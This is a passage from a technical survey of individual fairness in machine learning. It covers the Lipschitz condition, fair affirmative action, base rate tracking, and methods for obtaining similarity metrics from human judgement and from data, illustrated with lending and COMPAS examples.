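A regulator can use the theorem to check a proposed metric. If the earthmover distance between people with and without some attribute is small, no procedure that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can treat the two groups very differently, even if other data reveal the attribute. If the distance is large, the metric gives the group little protection.

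*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines both individual and group fairness as limits on how much a model's outputs may change when the population changes in specified ways. In individual fairness, a person moves by at most some distance ρ, and the model's output may move by at most L × ρ, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Other permitted changes to the population give the group definitions.

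### Groups that lie far apart

The earlier example of the hostile bank shows what happens when the distance between groups is large. In the protected group, S, 90 of the 100 people were low scorers, compared with 90 of the 900 in the other group, T. Suppose that people with the same kind of score are at distance 0 and that low and high scorers are at distance 1. For S to have the same distribution of scores as T, 80% of the people in S would have to move from low to high, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. The bank can satisfy the Lipschitz condition while showing its better loan to 10% of S and 90% of T.

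If a regulator also demanded equal rates, the bank would have to ignore credit scores. The Lipschitz condition requires the bank to give all low scorers the same chance, p, and all high scorers the same chance, q. The rates are 0.9p + 0.1q for S and 0.1p + 0.9q for T, which are equal only if p equals q. As Dwork and colleagues noted, treating everyone identically is fair but takes no account of the vendor's losses.

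They proposed a compromise that they called fair affirmative action. It keeps equal rates and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups:

1. Match each member of S, at random, with members of T. The matches must spread S evenly over T, give similar members of S similar chances of each match, and keep the average distance between matched people as small as possible.
2. Solve the Fairness LP for T alone, and treat each member of S like the person they were matched with. The loss function for T includes the vendor's losses on the members of S who are matched there.

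In the bank's case, step 1 matches a low scorer in S with a high scorer in T eight times out of nine. Suppose the bank does best by showing the better loan only to T's high scorers, even counting its losses on S. The table compares the resulting chances with those under two other rules.

| | Number | Lipschitz condition only | Equal rates, no limits between groups | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
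| S, low score | 90 | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| S, high score | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| T, low score | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T, high score | 810 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rate for S | | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Rate for T | | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The fourth column shows why the matching matters. If the regulator demands only equal rates and drops every limit between the groups, a hostile bank can set up a self-fulfilling prophecy by choosing the wrong members of S. Fair affirmative action prevents this here because S's ten high scorers can only be matched with high scorers in T.

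The procedure guarantees equal rates, up to any small tolerance built into the matching, and preserves the Lipschitz condition within each group but not between groups. In this example, a low scorer in S has an 89% chance of the better loan, while a low scorer in T has none. Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on such violations under total variation distance. For each member of S, the violation is the largest amount by which their treatment differs from that of anyone in T beyond what the metric permits. The average violation is at most the average distance in the matching, and here both equal 0.8.

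Dwork and colleagues thought relaxing the limits between groups was especially reasonable when distances between groups are less reliable than distances within them. They also suggested leaving the vendor's losses on S out of step 2 if the vendor knows little about S, or if the law gives S a special status because of past discrimination. They did not solve the case of several overlapping protected groups.

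*Matching Code and Law* (2017) likewise concludes that individual fairness makes sense only within groups, because it will typically conflict with group fairness. Its algorithm moves each group's scores part of the way towards a common distribution, and the decision-maker chooses how far. The paper also departs from the Lipschitz condition by penalising treatment that is too similar. It argues that treating someone like a much less qualified member of their own group is hardly fairer than treating them differently from an equal.

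#### Adjusting the metric

The alternative is to keep the Lipschitz condition for everyone and change the distances. Dwork and colleagues described this as taking all the metrics that put S and T a small earthmover distance apart and choosing the one closest to the original. They linked it to a common argument for affirmative action, that the original metric may miss potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. The strongest members of S should then count as similar to the strongest members of T, even if their records differ. Some college admissions offices do something like this by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

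In the example with three scores, adding 0.2 to the score of everyone in S makes the groups identical. Every procedure that satisfies the condition under the new metric then has exactly equal rates. A fixed bonus does not always make the groups identical. If the bank scored low as 0 and high as 1, adding 1 to the score of everyone in S would put the ten high scorers in S above everyone in T, and the earthmover distance would still be 0.2.

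### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Many researchers regard individual and group fairness as incompatible. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that pursue both, illustrates the problem with a model whose predictions differ between groups. Suppose a developer changes the predictions as little as possible to make them independent of group membership. The change has to depend on each person's group, so two people from different groups with identical features and identical original predictions now receive different results. If the metric places them at distance zero, this breaks the Lipschitz condition whatever the constant. The review cites *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) for the general claim that, under common conditions,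 both kinds of fairness can hold only in trivial cases.

The argument depends on changing the predictions as little as possible. In the three-score example, the lender could approve applicants who score 0 or 0.4 with 40% probability, and those who score 0.2 with 60% probability. Both groups would have an approval rate of 50%, the Lipschitz condition would hold, and the lender would not need to know anyone's group. But the lender would favour middling applicants over the best ones. The conflict is usually between three aims, which are similar treatment, equal rates and accurate decisions.

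The argument also assumes that the metric ignores group membership, which Binns (2019) questioned in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. He imagined an employer that adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A rejected man then points to women with very similar qualifications who were invited to interviews. Whether he has been wronged depends on what the recorded qualifications mean. Similarly, if a college decides that adversity lowers the SAT scores of group A's members by an average of 100 points, an applicant from A with 1500 points is similar to an applicant from B with 1600.

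Binns concluded that the important disagreement is about why the groups differ, and that each view has both an individual and a group version.

| Assumed reason for the difference | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. Equal calibration requires scores to be equally accurate in this sense for each group, but one group can have higher scores if its members repay more often.

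In Binns's lending example, men have better repayment records than women partly because bank clerks were more lenient with men's deadlines. A bank that accepts this explanation can adjust the similarity metric or equalise the rates, and under either policy a man may complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. If the bank finds that the records reflect personal choices, it has no reason to do either. On this account, individual and group fairness conflict when someone combines an individual measure based on one explanation with a group measure based on the other.

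The underlying principles therefore need not conflict, but the measures in a row can still disagree. Suppose a college attributes half of the difference between two groups to injustice. In the three-score example, it would add 0.1 to the scores of S. The remaining earthmover distance of 0.1 would allow a ten-point gap that statistical parity would forbid. The measures in the top row can also disagree. A model can be calibrated while giving every member of one group a score of two-thirds and every member of another a score of one-third, if those are the groups' actual rates. Two people who are identical apart from their group would then receive very different scores, which an unadjusted metric does not allow. Binns acknowledged that decision-makers will struggle to agree on how much of a difference is unjust, and that others may question their authority to decide.

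He also rejected the idea that individual fairness is special because it treats people as individuals. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises about groups, only smaller ones. Räz disagreed, because a metric based on enough features could place every person at a distance of 1 from everyone else, allowing a separate judgement of each. However, Räz also pointed out that such a metric rules out almost nothing.

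### Base rate tracking

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) argued that the idea behind the Lipschitz condition works better for groups than for individuals. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property that a model predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 30% of one group and 20% of another default, the first group's average score should be ten points higher.

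This requirement makes the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Its upper limit, that the difference in scores may not exceed the difference in base rates, is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups, with the difference in base rates replacing the similarity metric and average scores replacing individual outcomes. The requirement also sets a lower limit, that the difference in scores may not be smaller than the difference in base rates. For individuals, a lower limit would require treating dissimilar people differently, which Dwork and colleagues did not demand.

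Eva preferred the group version because base rates measure similarity clearly. He saw no principled way to measure how similar two individuals are, since equally accurate models can yield different metrics and human judges may be biased.

The Lipschitz condition and base rate tracking sometimes impose the same limit. If the three scores in the first example are true chances of default, the base rates are 10% and 30%, and both criteria allow a gap of at most 20 points. But base rate tracking can be stricter. In Räz's example, if the original percentages are true chances, both groups have a base rate of 50%, so base rate tracking allows no gap, while the Lipschitz condition allows up to 20 points.

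Base rate tracking is much weaker within groups. The earlier rule of inviting all finance students rejected every talented student in the minority, yet it satisfies base rate tracking perfectly because half of each group was talented and the employer invited half of each group. A suitable similarity metric would rule it out. Eva conceded a similar point, that swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group does not change the group's average. He replied that the Lipschitz condition has no real advantage until someone supplies the metric, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect the problem in many realistic cases.

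Equal error rates do expose the finance rule, but combining them with base rate tracking is often impossible. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, considered a version of equal error rates called equalised odds. Let f be the average risk score of the people in a group who lack the property, and let g be the average shortfall from a score of 1 among those who have it. Equalised odds requires f and g to be the same for every group. If a group's base rate is b, a little algebra gives

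average score − base rate = f − b × (f + g).

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same for every group. If f and g are also the same for every group, b must be too, unless f and g are both zero. The two criteria are compatible only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The students' base rates happened to be equal, but borrowers' base rates often differ between groups.

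Eva also suggested adding calibration. Stewart and colleagues proved that calibration implies base rate tracking, so a regulator who requires calibration does not need to require base rate tracking separately.

Group criteria also require someone to choose the groups. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that if some people have the predicted property and others do not, only a perfect predictor satisfies base rate tracking for every possible way of dividing the population. If each group is one person, each base rate is either 0 or 1, and every score must differ from that base rate by the same amount in the same direction. Scores cannot go above 1 or below 0, so a score cannot be too high for someone who has the property or too low for someone who lacks it, and the difference must be zero. In practice, a regulator can apply base rate tracking only to selected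 groups, and selecting them requires a moral judgement, as does choosing a metric. The base rates may also result from unfair treatment, as with the lenient clerks in Binns's example. Eva set aside the question of whether it is fair for scores to follow such rates.

### Methods that pursue both

Benítez-Peña and colleagues tabulated 16 works that deal with both kinds of fairness, including those by Dwork and colleagues and by Binns. About 60% intervene while the model is being trained, and the most common technique is to add two penalties to the training objective:

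prediction error + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness.

In the bank's case, suppose that all high scorers see the better loan, that no low scorers in T do, and that low scorers in S see it with probability p. The gap between the groups' rates is then 0.8 − 0.9p, and the gap between low scorers in the two groups is p. Each ten-point increase in p narrows the first gap by nine points and widens the second by ten, until the groups' rates are equal at about p = 0.89. The developer's choice of the weights λ₁ and λ₂ determines the value of p in the final model.

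Measurements on real data also show a trade-off. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes how Wanying Zhou took the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict income, and applied a technique that reduces differences between groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite Zhou's 2022 thesis as evidence that improving group fairness can make individual fairness worse. They also describe work that questions whether this conflict is inevitable. That work requires similar treatment to also match people's true outcomes, and it suggests that some trade-offs come from biased data.

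The size of any measured trade-off depends on how researchers measure individual fairness. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* divides the difference between two people's outcomes by the distance between them, and reports the 99th percentile of this ratio instead of its maximum. The percentile is more stable, but it ignores the 1% of pairs with the highest ratios. Among 1,000 people, that is about 5,000 pairs, any of which could badly violate the Lipschitz condition.

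The evidence also comes from a narrow range of data. Thirteen of the 16 works used Adult, German Credit or COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants. Only 56% of the methods have public code, and reported running times range from a fraction of a second to several hours. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found only one study that systematically compared fairness, accuracy and computing requirements.

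They also found little guidance on how to choose the weights or make them comply with legal requirements. Most of the methods require every person's protected attributes during training, which organisations rarely have.

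## Obtaining the similarity metric from human judgement

The theorems assume a similarity metric, but someone has to produce it. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, the metric would reflect how similar people truly are for a given task. Where that isn't known, they would accept the best approximation that society could agree on.

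### Metrics already in use

Dwork and colleagues argued that many organisations already use a metric without calling it one. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine test scores and grades. These scores also rank people from worse to better, which a metric does not have to do. A metric that combines several attributes may not produce a ranking.

Their medical example was AALIM, a system that helps cardiologists diagnose a patient by finding similar earlier patients. It compares heart ultrasound videos, heart sounds, ECGs and doctors' reports. The system therefore must identify similar patients accurately, but it did not provide the numerical distances that the Lipschitz condition requires.

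"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests that comparisons between groups would be the hardest part of building the metric. Machine learning might supply distances within a protected group or within the rest of the population, but comparing people from different groups may take human insight. The paper proposes first building a metric for the general population and then matching each member of the protected group with a comparable person outside it.

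Suppose a panel of experts can state the correct distance between any two people, but each answer takes a lot of work. A group of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues asked how few answers would be enough to estimate every distance to within a factor of C. They thought that methods for building sparse networks, like those privacy researchers use for maps, might help if some fraction of the distances were allowed to be badly wrong.

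### Comparing everyone with a reference person

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) defines a submetric as an estimate of the distance between people that never exceeds the true distance. A regulator can use any submetric in place of the true metric, because a lender that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the submetric also satisfies it under the true metric. The lender loses some freedom when the submetric underestimates a distance, but an overestimate may let it treat two people more differently than it should.

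The judge in this method is an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers two kinds of question:

- Is person a closer to b or to c? Ilvento expected people to find this fairly easy.
- What is the distance between a and b, as a number? People are not used to making such judgements consistently, so the method asks for as few as possible.

The method chooses one person, r, as a representative and estimates the distance between any two others, x and y, as

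|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this is never more than the true distance. To obtain it, the method sorts everyone by distance from r, using only the easy questions. The next step is to ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen error α, the method splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in that part of the list the same distance from r. The resulting estimates can exceed the true distances by at most α, and the regulator can subtract α to remove that excess.

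For 1,000 people, sorting takes about 9,000 easy comparisons. If α is 0.1 and no distance exceeds 1, the arbiter then gives at most about 140 numerical answers. For a fixed α, the number of numerical answers grows only with the logarithm of the population.

Estimates based on a single representative can be much smaller than the true distance. In the earlier example of three loan applicants, the distances were 0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. If A is the representative, the estimate for B and C is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is correct. If B is the representative, the estimate for A and C is only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the lender would have to treat them more alike than the true metric requires. Two people at the same distance from the representative get an estimate of zero, however different they are.

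Ilvento's remedy was to use several representatives and take the largest estimate for each pair. If one member of a pair is within a distance γ of some representative, the largest estimate falls short of the true distance by at most 2γ. Randomly chosen representatives will be close to most people if the population is tightly packed. For example, if 5% of the population is close to any typical person, a 95% chance of success requires about 134 representatives under Ilvento's formula. Sorting 1,000 people by distance from each representative would take about 1.2 million comparisons in total.

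Fewer representatives might be enough in practice. Ilvento argued that someone comparing college applicants can't hold two entire applications in mind, and probably judges the applicants by a few underlying qualities such as talent and work ethic. A metric with so few dimensions needs fewer representatives.

To cover people the arbiter has never seen, the method assumes that a computer can learn from examples whether someone is within a given distance of a representative. It also assumes that there is only one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree, and that their answers are consistent and do not change over time. In a more realistic version, the arbiter may call a comparison "too close to call" and give slightly inaccurate numbers. The number of numerical questions then no longer grows with the population, but the errors in the metric are larger.

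### Pairs that must be treated alike

It is possible to skip the metric and apply people's judgements directly to a model. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, proposed showing people pairs of individuals, A and B, and offering four answers:

- A and B must receive the same treatment.
- A must be treated at least as well as B.
- B must be treated at least as well as A.
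- There is no constraint.

The second and third answers go beyond the Lipschitz condition, which limits how differently two people are treated but not which of them is treated better. But the answers contain less information than a metric, because nobody says how similar A and B are.

Satisfying every answer exactly may be impossible without treating everyone alike, so the method allows two kinds of slack. The first, γ, is the largest gap that does not count as a violation. Suppose a judge says that B should be treated at least as well as A, but the model gives A an 80% chance of a loan and B a 50% chance. The gap is 0.3, so if γ is 0.1, the excess violation is 0.2. The second, η, limits the average excess over all the pairs shown, with each pair weighted by the share of judges who asked for that constraint.

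The training algorithm works like a two-player game. One player repeatedly chooses the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties, and the other raises the penalties on pairs that the model treats too differently. A random mixture of the models chosen during training is nearly as accurate as the best model that satisfies the constraints, and violates them only slightly more than allowed. Jung and colleagues also proved that, given enough people and pairs, the average violation among new people will be close to that in the training data. Because this guarantee covers only the average over pairs and judges, the model may still treat a particular pair badly.

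The judges' answers don't have to follow any pattern or agree with one another. The main assumption is that the algorithm has access to a program that can find the best model for an ordinary prediction problem. This is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice the algorithm relies on approximate methods.

### Learning from an auditor's objections

People may also recognise unfair treatment even if they could not have described the rule in advance. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) studies a system that makes decisions in rounds, such as a lender that considers a few applicants each day. After each round, an auditor sees every applicant's chance of selection and names all the pairs of applicants whose chances differ by more than their distance allows. The auditor never says what the distance is or how serious the violation was.

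Their algorithm has two guarantees. Its total shortfall in earnings, compared with the best fair policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. For any chosen size of violation, the number of rounds with a larger violation stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. That limit grows with the square of the number of applicants per round and slightly faster than the square of the number of features recorded about each applicant.

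The guarantees rely on strong assumptions. The expected benefit of choosing an applicant must be a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The auditor's metric must be a Mahalanobis distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance after a fixed rescaling and mixing of the features. The auditor must also catch every violation.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) removed most of these assumptions. Its auditor names only one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one, and can ignore gaps that exceed the permitted difference by less than a tolerance α. The auditor's distances can take any form, violate the triangle inequality and change from round to round. The method converts the auditor's reports into input for an ordinary online learning algorithm. The share of rounds with a violation then approaches zero, as does the average shortfall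 in accuracy compared with the most accurate policy that is fair in every round.

If applicants arrive at random from a fixed population, the average of all the policies used also works for new people. After T rounds, the share of pairs that it treats too differently is at most of order 1/T^(1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds of auditing. The definition of "too differently" also allows a similar amount of extra slack.

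Both methods use one auditor at a time. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows a panel whose members disagree. The panel can use any voting rule that considers each pair of people separately and never drops a complaint because more auditors support it. Suppose three auditors would object to differences of more than 10, 20 and 50 percentage points between two applicants' chances. Under majority rule, the panel objects when the difference exceeds 20 points, as the second auditor would. If one objection is enough, the panel objects above 10 points, as the first auditor would. Bechavod proved that under every such rule, the panel judges each pair as one of its members would, although that member may differ between pairs. An algorithm can therefore learn from a panel in the same way as from a single auditor.

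Bechavod also gave a faster algorithm. If the number of rounds grows 10,000-fold, the algorithm's limit on the total shortfall in accuracy grows 100-fold and its limit on violations grows 1,000-fold. The limits grow faster if the system learns the true outcome only for the people it accepts, as a lender does when it sees repayments only from borrowers.

All three methods have practical drawbacks that the theorems do not cover. The auditor objects only after the system has made its choice, so some applicants face unfair odds while the system learns. The auditor also needs to see each person's chances, which cannot be inferred from the final decisions alone. The methods compare only people who appear in the same round. Gillen and colleagues defended this restriction because it lets the system improve without having to stay consistent with decisions it made before it learned the metric.

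### What people answered

Researchers have tried these ideas mostly on criminal justice data. For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant read about the same 200 defendants, rated from one to five how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether they would grant bail. The survey took about 71 minutes.

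The participants were correct about 62.4% of the time, and they applied very different standards. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5% of them and others to none. For defendants rated "likely" to reoffend, individual participants granted bail in anywhere from 0% to 95.6% of cases.

Wang and colleagues then fitted Mahalanobis distances to the risk ratings. The fitted distances were only slightly better than ordinary distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to that of a third. It isn't clear that these distances measure fairness, because participants earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched what the defendants later did. They therefore had a reason to predict accurately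 whether or not they thought the result was fair.

Jung and colleagues asked more directly, showing 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asking whether the two in each pair should be treated equally. The descriptions included each defendant's race but not whether they had reoffended. The researchers then trained a separate model on the constraints from each student's answers.

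The constraints' effect on accuracy varied widely among students. With no constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of the time. Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness with a small increase in errors. For others, the algorithm could do little better than mix the most accurate model with random guessing. More constraints generally led to more errors (the correlation was about 0.69), but error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points among students with about 16 constraints.

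Fifty pairs are a tiny part of the 17 million possible in the dataset. But the researchers used simple linear models, so a constraint on one pair also affects how the model treats many other people. When they pooled all 1,432 constraints, the model could keep its original accuracy if it violated the average constraint by about 25%. They concluded that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. The researchers measured these results on the training data, so the results do not show how well the models would treat new defendants.

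#### Whether to count race, sex and age

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) explains that researchers often choose individual fairness when they survey the public because comparing two people takes less mental effort and mathematical ability than judging statistics about groups. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, used such comparisons to test which attributes a metric should include. They noted that no US statute or regulation had yet put individual fairness into practice.

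Researchers chose 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories and told participants that an AI model had classified one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. One group of participants saw only the criminal histories. Three other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. If seeing an attribute made people more willing to accept the different predictions, that would be a reason to leave it out of the metric.

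| Information shown | Answers of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| With race | 55.9% |
| With sex | 54.2% |
| With age | 58.5% |

None of the differences between the 234 participants' answers was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues also read the optional explanations. In 11 of the 13 that mentioned race, participants called the different predictions unfair and gave race no weight. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 62% used it to justify the different predictions, often on the grounds that a younger person has more time to commit crimes. The researchers concluded that a metric should include age and sex but ignore race. The ratings alone do not support that distinction. The case for including age also relies on US law, under which courts scrutinise distinctions by age less strictly than those by race or sex.

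The first row of the table is a bigger problem for anyone designing a metric. The researchers had selected these pairs as highly similar, yet participants accepted opposite predictions in more than half of their answers. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but one had one conviction and the other had two. Participants may have thought that such a difference justified opposite predictions, or they may have trusted the model.

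#### How large a difference is acceptable

Whether two people are similar is a separate question from how differently they may be treated, and Shah (2026) asked the two separately in *Elicited Adaptation*. First, ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants, and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants. None of the annotators saw the defendants' race. Their agreement was moderate, with scores of 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

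Shah fitted a metric to each set of majority votes and used it to select similar pairs. Thirty Black and 30 white respondents then each judged whether the difference between the two defendants' predicted risks was acceptable in 200 of these pairs. Agreement was lower this time, at 0.40 and 0.43. Black respondents accepted 42% of the differences and white respondents 50%. The median tolerance, meaning the difference a respondent would accept half the time, was 3.9 percentage points among Black respondents and 6.3 among white respondents. Individuals varied too much for these medians to establish a difference between the two populations.

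The next step was to train models to respect these tolerances. The table shows how often each model exceeded the panels' tolerances and how accurate it was. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Model | Violation rate | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of 10 points | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
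| Trained with the panels' tolerances | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| First model, with every score moved nine-tenths of the way to 50% | 0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

Training with the panels' tolerances eliminated most of the violations and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer could easily satisfy the same limits by moving every score towards 50%, as the last row shows. This makes all the differences small but keeps every score on the same side of the 50% cut-off, so each defendant receives the same yes/no decision as before. The scores also become almost useless as estimates of risk. A regulator who asks people about differences in scores would therefore also need to check the decisions based on those scores.

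### Disagreement, cost and the choice of judges

Ilvento expected arbiters to disagree and would have been worried if they never did. When the disagreement is small, a regulator can take the smallest distance any arbiter gives for each pair. When it is large, one arbiter may know more about some applicants, the display may be misleading, or society may have no shared view. Ilvento therefore recommended discussion, which would at least be about specific people.

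Taking the strictest answer for each pair can require much larger changes to a model's scores when the answers form a chain. Shah gives an example with four people whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another requires this only of the middle two. A model can meet either standard without moving any score by more than 1/12. To meet both, it has to move some score by at least 1/4, because the three limits together allow a difference of at most 1/2 between the first person and the last. Shah proved that with n people, meeting several standards at once can require moving scores up to n − 1 times as far as meeting the most demanding one alone.

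A single person's answers can also conflict. If an arbiter says that P is closer to the representative than Q, Q is closer than S, and S is closer than P, Ilvento's method can't put the three in order. The methods of Jung and colleagues and of Bechavod and colleagues accept such answers, but inconsistent judgements can still restrict a model more than anyone intended, as can a metric that violates the triangle inequality.

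The number of questions is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues' participants spent about 21 seconds on each defendant. At that pace, the 9,000 comparisons needed to sort 1,000 people around one representative would take more than 50 hours, and sorting them around 134 representatives would take about 7,000 hours. Precise tolerances also require many questions. Shah proved that, for one family of cases, a few similarity questions are enough to find a correction at most twice as large as necessary, however many people there are. But to get close to the smallest possible correction, the number of answers needed about tolerances grows with the square of the population.

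How a question is presented may also affect the answer. Ilvento warned that comparing many people with the same representative could anchor an arbiter's judgement, and that details in a file could trigger implicit bias. One possible check is to ask the arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular judgement. If the arbiter says no, others can judge the same case after as much information about that attribute as possible has been removed. Some critics doubt that any such procedure can make arbiters' judgements a sound basis for fairness.

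Finally, someone has to choose the judges and the pairs they see. The studies used former jurors, students and people recruited online, and Nguyen and colleagues required their judges to have a bachelor's degree. Jung and colleagues acknowledged that COMPAS did not affect their students, and said a real application might ask prison inmates, whom they had found difficult to reach. Shah pointed out that judges who compare people only within their own community cannot prevent unfairness between communities. A model could give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in another a score of one without breaking any limit the judges set.

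Ilvento left the selection of arbiters to philosophy, policy and public debate, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. The regulator can correct a poor choice if it builds a separate metric from each arbiter's answers and then combines them, because it can later add or remove an arbiter without asking the others to start again.

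## Obtaining the similarity metric from data and causal models

Asking people to compare applicants is slow, and their answers often conflict, so some researchers infer the metric from data. They look for differences between people that should not matter for the task and remove those differences from the distance.

### Giving some differences no weight

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. They assumed that in many applications people agree about fairness more than they disagree. Most would accept, for example, that résumé-screening software should treat all first names alike. If a computer can learn how the data differ between comparable cases, such as résumés that differ only in the first name, it can ignore those differences everywhere.

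The computer represents each case as a list of numbers, or features. Let z be the list of differences between the features of x and y. The learned distance is a Mahalanobis distance, the type that other researchers have fitted to human judgements:

d(x, y) = √(zᵀΣz),

where Σ is a table of weights that determines how much each direction of difference counts. Mukherjee and colleagues mostly leave out the square root, but the squared distance can break the triangle inequality. If three people stand in a row, one unit apart, the squared distance from the first to the last is four, while the two steps add up to only two.

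Suppose a lender records each applicant's years of domestic credit history and number of domestic accounts. Experts match two recent immigrants with native-born applicants who are equally likely to repay. One immigrant has 2 years and 1 account, and her match has 6 years and 4 accounts. The other has 3 years and 2 accounts, and his match has 7 years and 5 accounts. Both pairs differ by 4 years and 3 accounts, so the lender should ignore differences in that direction. Projecting it out leaves only the perpendicular direction:

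d = |0.8 × difference in accounts − 0.6 × difference in years|.

The table shows four pairs of applicants who are equally far apart by ordinary distance.

| Difference in years | Difference in accounts | Ordinary distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| −3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The new distance applies to everyone, so two native-born applicants who differ by 4 years and 3 accounts are also at distance zero, even if one built up the longer record by repaying reliably.

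#### Learning from comparable groups

The method that Mukherjee and colleagues call FACE finds such directions from groups of comparable examples:

1. Subtract the group's average from each member's features. This removes what the members have in common and leaves mostly variation that should not matter.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation across all the groups.
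3. Give those directions no weight, and give every perpendicular direction full weight.

In the lending example, the first pair averages 4 years and 2.5 accounts, and each applicant differs from that average by 2 years and 1.5 accounts. The second pair gives the same result, so a single direction explains all the variation.

Real groups also differ in relevant ways, and FACE may treat some of those differences as irrelevant. Mukherjee and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error in the weights. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the rest stays at 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of irrelevant to other variation within the groups. If r is 11, this part is 0.1. If r is 2, it is 1, the largest error possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

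#### Learning from labelled pairs

Their other method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is

2 / (1 + e^D),

where D is the squared distance between the two cases. The probability is 100% when D is 0, 54% when D is 1 and 9% when D is 3. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual labels more probable. After each adjustment it corrects any weights that would make a squared distance negative.

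FACE makes better use of large, uniform groups. EXPLORE is better at handling inconsistent labels and comparable pairs that also differ in relevant ways. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns a Mahalanobis distance from answers about which of two people is more similar to a third.

#### Results on words and incomes

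Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers learned from text. They gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as a single group of comparable words. They gave EXPLORE 50,000 pairs of names labelled comparable, and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word labelled not comparable. They then measured how strongly the embeddings linked certain words. The table gives some of the effect sizes, where zero means no association.

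| Association | Ordinary distance | EXPLORE | FACE, 50 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| European- or African-American names with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.36 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Male or female names with career or family | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics or arts with male or female terms | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
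| Young or old people's names with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.16 |

The harmless association with flowers and insects remained. Of seven unwanted associations, each method made five statistically insignificant, although some of these were still moderately large. The link between mathematics and men hardly weakened, perhaps because the training examples included names but no other gendered words. FACE made four associations insignificant when it removed 3 directions, three when it removed 10 and five when it removed 50, so a developer cannot assume that removing more directions is always better.

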